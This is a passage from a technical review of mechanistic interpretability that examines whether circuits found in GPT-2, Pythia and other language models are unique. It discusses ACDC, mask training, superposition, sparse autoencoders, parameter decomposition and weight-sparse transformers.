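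ACDC also gave inconsistent circuits when Chen and colleagues reran it on IOI, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. Under resample ablation, 608 edges appeared in at least one run, but only 174 appeared in every run. Under zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 did. Redundancy would explain this well, because in the OR network ACDC deletes whichever path it tests first and then has to keep the other.

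### What the different circuits share

When Chen and colleagues removed $A$ from GPT-2 and kept everything else, including about 93% of $B$'s edges, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Removing $B$ had the same effect. If $A$ and $B$ were separate mechanisms running side by side, like the two paths in the OR network, cutting one should have left the other working.

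The likely explanation is either that both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share or that $B$ works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In either case, the intact model doesn't contain two independent mechanisms. But the training rewarded masks whose removal breaks the task, so the search may have missed pairs that are independent.

The shared edges deserve more attention than an overlap of 4.1% suggests. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so $A$ and $B$ share twice the number expected by chance, even though the search was designed to keep their overlap low. More importantly, the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits get over 90% of IOI prompts right on their own, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit can add at most ten percentage points of accuracy. Many of those edges may be unnecessary ones that the sparsity penalty was too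 weak to remove, in which case it hardly matters that they differ between runs. Testing minimality edge by edge would show how many edges each circuit uses.

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest working part of this core and found a three-edge path with an accuracy of 86.7%. When they excluded all three edges, the search never found an IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. They still argue, for two reasons, that the path is not an essential component.

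The search succeeded without the three edges when the IOI prompts were split by the order of the names, but this is weak evidence because splitting the task makes it much easier. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the first name in the sentence. A circuit for prompts of this type can always output the first name, and a circuit for the other type can always output the second, without detecting which name was repeated.

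The other reason is that removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below chance. This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, and removing one already breaks it. If the measurement is right, removing a second edge must lower accuracy by affecting the rest of the network. The measurement would be worth repeating.

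### Does a trained mask describe the intact model?

The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. No edges lead to the head's queries or keys, so it can't favour one position over another and spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. The first MLP receives only the embedded input, so it processes each word separately. The circuit therefore adds up one contribution per word, and a name that occurs twice is counted twice.

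This could solve IOI if the head *lowers* the logit of each word it reads, because the repeated name's logit would be lowered twice. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 works this way. In the intact model, however, it attends mostly to the correct name, so it lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by counting words, using a head that normally makes the model's answer worse. A simple test would be to use prompts that mention both names equally often before the blank. The three-edge circuit should do no better than guessing on them.

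Training a mask can therefore build a new mechanism out of parts of the old one. There are about $2^{6{,}400}$ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and the task does little to narrow the choice, because the masked network only has to rank one name above another in prompts made from 15 sentence templates. The same concern applies to powerful alignment maps, which can supply a computation that the network lacks.

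The circuits found for a task can differ less when the training target is stricter. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, which also trains a mask but uses resample or mean ablation. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.064 when they trained the masks only to choose the right answer, and 0.34 when they trained them to match the model's whole output distribution. On the Python task, the same change raised the lowest overlap from 0.11 to 0.34.

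They regard the higher figure as a misleading sign of stability, because matching the whole distribution forces the mask to keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name. This is partly right, since the IOI circuits grew from 320 edges to 498 on average. But a circuit should explain the model's behaviour, and a mask that matches only the model's top choice between two names has been tested on very little of it. This loose target probably causes much of the non-uniqueness in the headline result. An overlap of 0.34 still leaves a lot of disagreement, some of which could be noise in the extraction.

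### Collisions between sums of edges

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for expecting low-overlap circuits. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right name's logit. The edges worth 1 and 4 have the same total effect as those worth 2 and 3, so two circuits with no edges in common produce the same output. A network with thousands of edges should have a great many such coincidences.

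To make this precise, they assume that each edge $e$ contributes a fixed vector $\mathbf{s}_e$ to the outputs and that contributions add up, apart from a small error. The vector has $D$ entries, one for each measured logit on each prompt, and no entry is larger than $B$. A circuit with $s$ edges then has a total effect whose entries lie between $-sB$ and $sB$. Divide this range into cells of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than cells, so that

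$$\binom{E}{s}>\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil+1\Big)^{D},$$

where $E$ is the number of edges, then two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their effects differ by at most $\delta$. A further counting argument shows that if there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell has low overlap. Finally, if the model prefers its answer by a margin $\gamma$ and a circuit changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$, then the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

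The last step has a gap because the counting argument shows that two circuits behave like each other, but not that either behaves like the model. Two circuits that output the same nonsense would also satisfy it. The proof fills this gap by assuming that every circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The theorem as stated also assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Finally, contributions may add up after small changes to a network, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges, so they may not add up here.

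The inequality also fails once we measure enough outputs, because its right-hand side is at least $2^D$. The proof counts each head and MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits, so 156 prompts break the condition even if we measure only one number per prompt. With the usual 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,000 edges, the limit is about 6,400 prompts in the best case. If we measure all 50,257 logits, a single prompt breaks the condition. The theorem doesn't establish that faithful circuits are non-unique. But the counting suggests why coincidences become rarer as the target gets stricter, which fits the Edge Pruning result.

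### Backup parts and parallel paths

A model can also have more than one way to produce a behaviour without using them all at once. Wang and colleagues found *backup heads* in the IOI circuit that do little in a normal run but copy the right name when someone ablates the usual heads. Chen and colleagues describe a similar effect that McGrath and colleagues found, the *Hydra effect*, in which another component compensates when an important head or layer is ablated. Chen and colleagues argue that their own circuits are different because all of them are active in a normal run.

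A small change to the OR network illustrates the difference. Keep $h_1=x$ and let the output be $h_1$ OR $h_2$, but let $h_2$ fire only if $x=1$ and $h_1=0$. It is now a backup, and on $x=1$ the two networks compare as follows:

| | Parallel paths | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ in a normal run | 1 | 0 |
| Output with $h_1$ set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $h_1$ set to 0 and $h_2$ held at its normal value | 1 | 0 |

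An ordinary ablation of $h_1$ can't distinguish the two networks. A search for standalone circuits can't either, because it would find two in each network, even though the backup network normally uses only one. Holding $h_2$ at its normal value while ablating $h_1$ distinguishes the networks, because it stops the backup from reacting.

Chen and colleagues ran their circuits with nearly everything else zeroed, so their results can't show that several circuits are active in a normal run. Better evidence of parallel paths comes from a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step.

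If a model has a main path and a backup, a researcher comparing normal runs for equivalence can reasonably treat the main path as the circuit, but disabling the behaviour still requires cutting both paths.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers also often change a model's answer by altering a small group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in an essay that after it removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model said that Simba, rather than Scar, had killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be altered to change an answer and whether altering a different set would have the same effect.

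The study used questions with two steps, like the *Lion King* one (the main character is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father). For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). If the model came to prefer the answer to the first step, the answer had flipped. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so it was possible to test them all:

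| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer all 12 neurons flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two separate subsets each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. For 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer. Across the three models, this was true of 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 with a bigger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split isn't reliable.

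The pattern makes sense because the neurons' effects nearly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can flip the answer, so we can find two separate groups. If the lead is 4, flipping it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must share some neurons. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Two separate subsets that flip an answer may therefore be parts of one mechanism, so finding them doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

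In a control experiment on questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant that the model needs rather than information about a particular city. This is another concern for any circuit found by zero ablation, including those of Chen and colleagues, because two circuits can supply such constants differently but process the prompt's content in the same way.

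This was a small study of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and it considered only subsets of 12 preselected neurons. It also measured which neurons are enough to change an answer rather than which are enough to produce it.

### Choosing the smallest circuit

When several circuits are faithful, choosing the smallest doesn't always leave only one. The two paths in the OR network, for example, are the same size. Méloux and colleagues also question why one extra node should rule out a completely different explanation. Their XOR networks had many sparse circuits, so sparsity didn't single one out.

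The smallest circuit may also be the wrong one. If the tolerance accepts 86.7% accuracy, choosing by size favours the three-edge path over every larger IOI circuit, but that path probably works by a shortcut that the intact model doesn't use. Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but training doesn't guarantee that a model uses the smallest subgraph that can do the task.

Even where there is one smallest circuit, finding it can be very hard. Consider a network whose output fires if any hidden unit fires, and whose hidden units each respond to certain inputs:

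| Hidden unit | Fires on inputs |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| $h_2$ | 4, 5, 6 |
| $h_3$ | 1, 4 |
| $h_4$ | 2, 5 |
| $h_5$ | 3, 6 |

The circuit with $h_1$ and $h_2$ covers all six inputs, and so does the circuit with $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_5$. Both are minimal in the sense that removing any unit would leave at least one input uncovered, but only the first is the smallest possible. A method that deletes units one at a time could end up with either circuit, depending on which unit it deletes first.

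Finding the smallest circuit in networks like this is the same as the *set cover* problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A researcher who reports the smallest circuit in a language model has therefore usually found only the smallest one their method came across. This hardness doesn't imply that the circuit is non-unique, since a problem can have a single answer that is hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) covers such questions more generally, and Méloux and colleagues cite it as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

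### Experiments that would settle it

Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or many is still open, but a few experiments on the existing circuits would help a lot.

The simplest test is to cut only the 96 edges that $A$ and $B$ share and leave the rest of the model intact. If accuracy falls to about 46%, the two circuits depend on a common bottleneck and are more accurately called variants of one circuit. If accuracy stays near 100%, the shared edges can't explain why removing either circuit breaks the task, and the next step is to study how each circuit interacts with the rest of the model.

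Researchers should also compare each circuit's activations when it runs alone with those in a normal run. They could then use interchange interventions to test whether $A$, $B$ and the full model respond the same way when they change, for example, the signal for which name was repeated. If $A$ and $B$ both match the full model, they play the same causal roles despite their different edges. If neither does, the masks have created mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use.

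Two final controls are to train masks for a behaviour GPT-2 doesn't have, such as completing IOI sentences with the *repeated* name, and to run the original search on a copy of the model with random weights. If sparse masks reach high accuracy in either case, then finding 20 accurate masks isn't evidence that the model has 20 mechanisms, because a mask can succeed at a task without finding the model's own mechanism. If the search fails in both cases, the argument for many real circuits becomes much stronger.

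## What superposition does to the units being compared

The number of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small also depends on which parts we build circuits from. The search that found 20 circuits used attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, but training doesn't force each of these parts to have only one function. Networks often use *superposition*, representing more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

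### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, each between 0 and 1. We can give them directions 120° apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\quad w_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The layer's state is $x=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of $x$ with the feature's direction and replace a negative result with 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies a larger version of this model. Any two directions have a dot product of −½, and this nonzero value is the *interference* between the features.

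| Features equal to 1 | Dot products | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, but two active features halve each other's readings and three reduce them all to zero, so the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) points out that positive interference is worse because the ReLU doesn't remove it. With five features in a pentagon, each active feature adds 0.31 to its neighbours' readings. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference, but it would also lower the active feature's own reading to 0.69.

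A circuit that reads $f_2$ and one that reads $f_3$ both need both neurons, so their edges overlap completely, even if $f_2$ means "a name has been repeated" and $f_3$ means "this text is in French". The circuits differ only in the sign of one weight. If we set the second neuron to zero, both circuits read ¼ whichever of the two features is active, so the ablation damages two unrelated behaviours.

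The opposite error happens when one computation is spread over many parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One of its heads attends mostly to the previous token, so an analyst comparing heads would call it the previous-token head. But other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of weight components, one for queries and one for keys, produces much of this attention in all of them. If one extraction kept only the first head and another kept only its neighbour, the two circuits would share no heads, even though both rely on the same pair of components. The heads do differ in what they copy, because they move information from separate subspaces.

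### Comparing features instead of neurons

One remedy is to use features as the nodes. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a *dictionary*, whose entries are called *latents*. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several layers. They then traced individual prompts through this *replacement model* to produce an *attribution graph* for each one. The graph's nodes include the active latents, the input tokens and the output logits, and its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. On this view, two inputs have the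 same circuit if their graphs connect the same latents in the same way. In the triangle example, $f_2$ and $f_3$ would be separate nodes, so their circuits would no longer look identical.

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP exactly, so the graphs also need *error nodes* to represent the difference between their outputs. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, computes the effects of error nodes alongside those of latents and tokens. Suppose two graphs have identical latents, but a third of the influence on each answer comes from error nodes. The error nodes have the same labels in both graphs, but their contents could be unrelated. The match then covers only two-thirds of the computation, and researchers should report that share with any claim that two graphs are the same.

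Low error isn't enough either, because transcoders can learn to compensate for one another's mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 under their training conditions, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's errors. The second kind did badly on the original activations. All of these transcoders learned to preserve the model's final output, whereas the usual method trains each one to copy its own layer, which should leave less room for compensation.

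The dictionary is also a choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, combined latents from SAEs of different sizes and found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the directions in other SAEs' dictionaries and found that a latent from a large SAE often breaks down into several latents from a smaller one. Neither size gives a complete list of basic features.

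Dictionary size can change which inputs count as equivalent. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for opening brackets, and a larger one has separate latents for round and angle brackets. A prompt with "(" and a prompt with "<" share a latent in the small dictionary but not in the large one, although the model is the same. Such splitting is common. In the four-layer model, 57% of the latents in a transcoder with about 4,000 entries had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who keep using SAEs should choose a size that suits the task. That seems reasonable, but equivalence claims based on different dictionary sizes aren't directly comparable.

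Dictionaries also change with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seeds, and measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart. The average was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones with the usual training. It fell to 0.44 and 0.35 with training on the model's final output.

### Comparing the weights that an input needs

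Latents describe the results of a computation. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits up the weights that perform it. The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components and trains them so that each input needs only a few. Each APD component is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, that avoids the guess. It splits each weight matrix into pieces called *subcomponents*:

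$$W^l\approx\sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

The *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much input $x$ needs subcomponent $c$. To test the scores, we multiply each subcomponent by

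$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1],$$

and the output should stay about the same for *every* choice of the numbers $r_c$. If the score is 0.3, we can scale the subcomponent by anything from 0.3 to 1. If it is 0, we can remove all or part of it. Two inputs then run the same circuit if they need the same subcomponents.

Allowing every combination of removals matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 2. Both therefore get a score of 1, whereas a method that only tests removing them together could drop them.

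A small network learns to predict the scores while the subcomponents themselves are being learned. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g_c^l(x)|^p.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ compares the network's output under random values of $r$ with its original output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$ does the same one layer at a time. The final sum keeps the scores low. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tested in the paper, including two on which APD struggled.

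However, random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved to language models, they found that deliberately searching for bad masks could make the output worse than random. Their 2026 successor to SPD, called VPD, therefore also trains against masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are needed on many inputs. Without it, one subcomponent can contain several unrelated circuits that never run together, and inputs processed by different circuits would appear to match. Suppose a subcomponent contains two such circuits, each needed on four inputs. The scores add up to 8 whether or not we split it. The new penalty is $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ for the combined version and $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$ for the split one (before averaging over the batch), so training favours the split.

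### A princess and a prince

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split the four-layer model into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which 205 are needed at an average token position. They then found the subcomponents behind two predictions: "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". The circuits had 150 and 160 subcomponents and shared 95, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The shared part includes a path that detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. A path that carries "female" forward from "princess" appears only in the "her" circuit. A useful comparison should show, as this one does, where two computations agree and where they differ.

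The 0.44 itself is harder to interpret because the two extractions used different sparsity penalties, 0.09 for the princess prompt and 0.05 for the prince prompt. Some subcomponents are also active on nearly every token, so we would need the overlap between two unrelated prompts as a baseline.

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a looser test, using the scores themselves as masks with no random or worst-case variations. Each prompt then needed only six subcomponents, and the two sets had none in common. The overlap between the same two prompts is therefore 0.44 or 0, depending on how robust we require the circuits to be.

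The larger circuits are more credible. The six subcomponents for the princess prompt give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model, but worst-case masks reduce it to less than 0.0005. These six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer when everything else is off, but they don't stop other parts of the model from producing a different one. Even the 150-subcomponent circuit is incomplete, since worst-case masks lower its probability for "her" to 0.443.

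For the whole model, the KL divergence under worst-case masks rose from 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps to 40 after 320 steps. A causal importance of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can do without a subcomponent. Superposition makes some of this sensitivity unavoidable. Suppose 100 unused circuits each push a logit up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they usually shift it by about 0.1, but if an optimiser removes all the ones that push down, the rest shift it by about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by using the same masks for a whole batch of inputs in their evaluation, so that the optimiser can't tune them to the noise on a single input. They say they don't know how much robustness to require.

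Parameter decomposition also doesn't determine whether the OR network has one mechanism or two. The network's first weight matrix copies $x$ to both hidden units, so one subcomponent can cover both copies, and one subcomponent can likewise cover the output matrix. The two paths are then a single mechanism. Alternatively, each path can have its own subcomponents, in which case $x=1$ needs only one of the paths, and either will do. If every score is 0 or 1, the two decompositions have the same total score, so the training objective doesn't favor either.

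The evidence for VPD's stability is mixed. With eight times as much capacity, its number of active subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active latents in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, which is good evidence against splitting in VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in their smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, but this is weaker evidence because the two decompositions weren't very similar.

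Across seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This measure is strict because it multiplies the similarity of the directions a subcomponent reads and writes. Taken separately, the read and write directions had average similarities of 0.52 and 0.48, slightly higher than for transcoders trained on the final output and clearly lower than for transcoders trained the usual way. An average of 0.28 could mean that about a quarter of the subcomponents recur almost exactly or that nearly all of them recur loosely, and these would have very different consequences for comparing circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt there is one correct decomposition and suggest there may be a space of equally faithful ones.

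### Training networks with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues changed the network instead of the analysis. They trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

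In such a network, "the same circuit" can again mean "the same edges", because each edge is more likely, though not certain, to have one job. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, but finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

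Even when a model's weights are sparse, a small circuit may not be the only one that explains a behavior. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so a circuit's size still depends on the chosen accuracy cutoff.

The larger difficulty is that the circuits belong to the sparse model, while most people want to understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. As with model stitching, good predictions from the mixture are only weak evidence that the two models share circuits. The evidence would be stronger if changing a variable in the sparse circuit had the predicted effect on the dense model through the bridge.

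### How many circuits fit in one network

All three remedies assume that a network contains separate circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* concludes that the number of small networks a larger one can hold is limited by their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the first paper's calculation of how errors build up over several layers.

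Suppose there are $T$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, in a network that is $D$ neurons wide. There aren't enough neurons to give each circuit its own, so $Td>D$. At most $z$ circuits are active on any one input. Each circuit neuron uses several network neurons, and no two circuit neurons from different circuits share more than one. From layer 2, the network's weights are

$$W=\sum_t E_t\,w_t\,U_t,$$

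where $U_t$ reads circuit $t$'s values from the previous layer, $w_t$ contains the circuit's own weights, and $E_t$ writes the results into the network.

In the first layer, active circuits interfere with one another where they share neurons, which gives an error of about $\sqrt{(z-1)d/D}$. Their signals also leak into inactive circuits. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights process this leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuits. The error in an active circuit at layer $l\ge2$ is therefore about

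$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}\;\frac{d}{D},$$

which depends on the total number of circuits as well as on how many are active. For 500 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, the formulas give these errors for a signal of size 1:

| Circuits active at once | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

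The formulas leave out constant factors, so the pattern is more reliable than the values. They also assume that the network suppresses noise. In this construction, a ReLU outputs zero unless an active circuit uses that neuron, which blocks most of the leaked signal. Without this suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, or 1.4 here, in every layer.

The number of circuits can therefore grow only as about $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, ignoring logarithms, while the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with $D$. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses extra layers to correct errors, which lets a network of width $n$ emulate a circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$, again ignoring logarithms, at any depth polynomial in the width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves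 both lower and upper bounds on the number of neurons that computation in superposition needs.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected theory with hand-coded networks of width $D=1{,}000$ that rotate two-dimensional vectors, using circuits of width $d=4$. With one circuit active at a time, the rough limit would be 62,500 circuits, but even 500 were hard to fit. In a comment on the post, one author says the construction works when $T(d/D)^2<0.004$. At this size, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would have fewer than 1,000 neurons in total and so could fit in the network without superposition. The theory may do better in much wider networks, but these tests don't show that.

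Real models may also contain fewer circuits than the theory allows. Bushnaq reports in the same post that GPT-2 small rarely seems to have more rank-one pieces than neurons in a layer, though he calls this a very early result. In the four-layer model, VPD found an average of about 415 active subcomponents per weight matrix, fewer than the 768 that an ordinary decomposition of a full-rank matrix needs. But VPD may be missing rarely used circuits. With random masks, the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after 27% of its training.

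### Equivalence within an error

These errors rule out exact equivalence even between two runs of the same circuit. If circuit 7 runs alongside circuit 12 on one network input and circuit 30 on another, the interference is different, so circuit 7's internal values will differ slightly even when its own input is the same.

We can instead require the values we read from the network to stay close to those of the ideal, noise-free circuit. With $A$ for the network's activations and $a_t$ for the ideal values, the condition is

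$$\|U_tA-a_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

on every input that uses circuit $t$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to be larger than the interference but less than half the difference between rival algorithms. In the three-number sum, $a+b$ and $b+c$ differ by at least 1 whenever $a$ and $c$ are different whole numbers, so a tolerance below ½ can tell them apart. Two networks that both meet the condition differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

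The condition needs a much larger tolerance if it has to hold on every input than if it only has to hold on average. For 500 circuits with four active at once, the estimated worst-case error is $\sqrt{z^2\log(T)\,T}\,d/D$, or about 0.89, while the average error in layer 2 is 0.18. A tolerance of 0.89 is nearly as large as the signal, so very different algorithms would count as equivalent.

Superposition doesn't always cause errors. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction with no noise as long as only one circuit is active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example with 64 circuits in layers of width 21. Exact equivalence is possible in that case, but a language model processing ordinary text presumably runs many circuits at once.

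The theory also gives some support to comparing circuits by their neurons. Any neuron that passes on a circuit's signal also passes on noise, so *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit will use only a small share of the neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also observes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights. In preliminary experiments, toy models connected each circuit to few neurons when trained on noisy inputs, but not when trained on clean ones. If large models do the same, unrelated circuits should share few neurons, and a high overlap would be stronger evidence that two circuits are related than it is in the triangle example.

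### Testing a choice of units

The most direct test would be to build networks with known circuits in superposition, then have people who don't know the design use SAEs, transcoders, or parameter decomposition to decide which pairs of inputs use the same circuits. SPD's success on toy models is a start, but a harder test would have several layers and several circuits active at once, because the theory predicts the largest errors there.

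We don't know the correct decomposition of a trained language model, but we can check whether the conclusions are stable. One test is to decompose the model twice with different seeds and compute the overlap between every pair of prompts in a set of 1,000 under each decomposition. If the two sets of overlaps are highly correlated, the low similarity between individual subcomponents matters little, because both decompositions group the inputs in much the same way. If they aren't, any claim that two prompts use the same circuit depends on the seed. The same test can compare SAE latents with subcomponents, since it doesn't require matching individual units.

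Two methods could agree on the units and both be wrong, so the units also have to predict the effects of new interventions. Researchers could look for pairs of prompts that match under one choice of units but not under another, edit a shared unit, and see whether both prompts change as predicted. Little evidence of this kind exists so far. Bushnaq and colleagues got their model to complete emoticons with "o" by editing one subcomponent by hand. But fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents for them.

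## When two inputs give different circuits

Sun's addition circuits fell into families according to the lengths of the two numbers, but these families aren't necessarily different ways of adding. A noise ceiling can show that two circuits differ by more than sampling alone would produce, but the model may still be running the same computation in both cases. Several edges may be interchangeable, and the inputs may only have changed which one the extraction method selected.

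### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task that requires the same computation for every input. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should answer with the target, which followed those five words the first time. The researchers grouped words into four bands based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions.

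The study used ACDC with resample ablation to find circuits in five Pythia models. Running it on three newly sampled datasets per condition gave 75 circuits. Every circuit was more accurate than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it left accuracy below 0.5%. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every word-frequency band, so rare words weren't much harder for them.

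Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands:

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
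| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The difference in overlap is only 0.013 to 0.032, but its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. These results alone might suggest that Pythia has special mechanisms for rare words.

### Cross-condition transfer

A more direct test is to run each band's circuit on the other bands' words. The last three columns of the table come from a version of this test. Let $U$ be the *universal core*, the edges that the circuits for all five conditions share, and let $C^*_b$ be the edges specific to band $b$. Adding $C^*_b$ to the core changes accuracy on band $b'$ by

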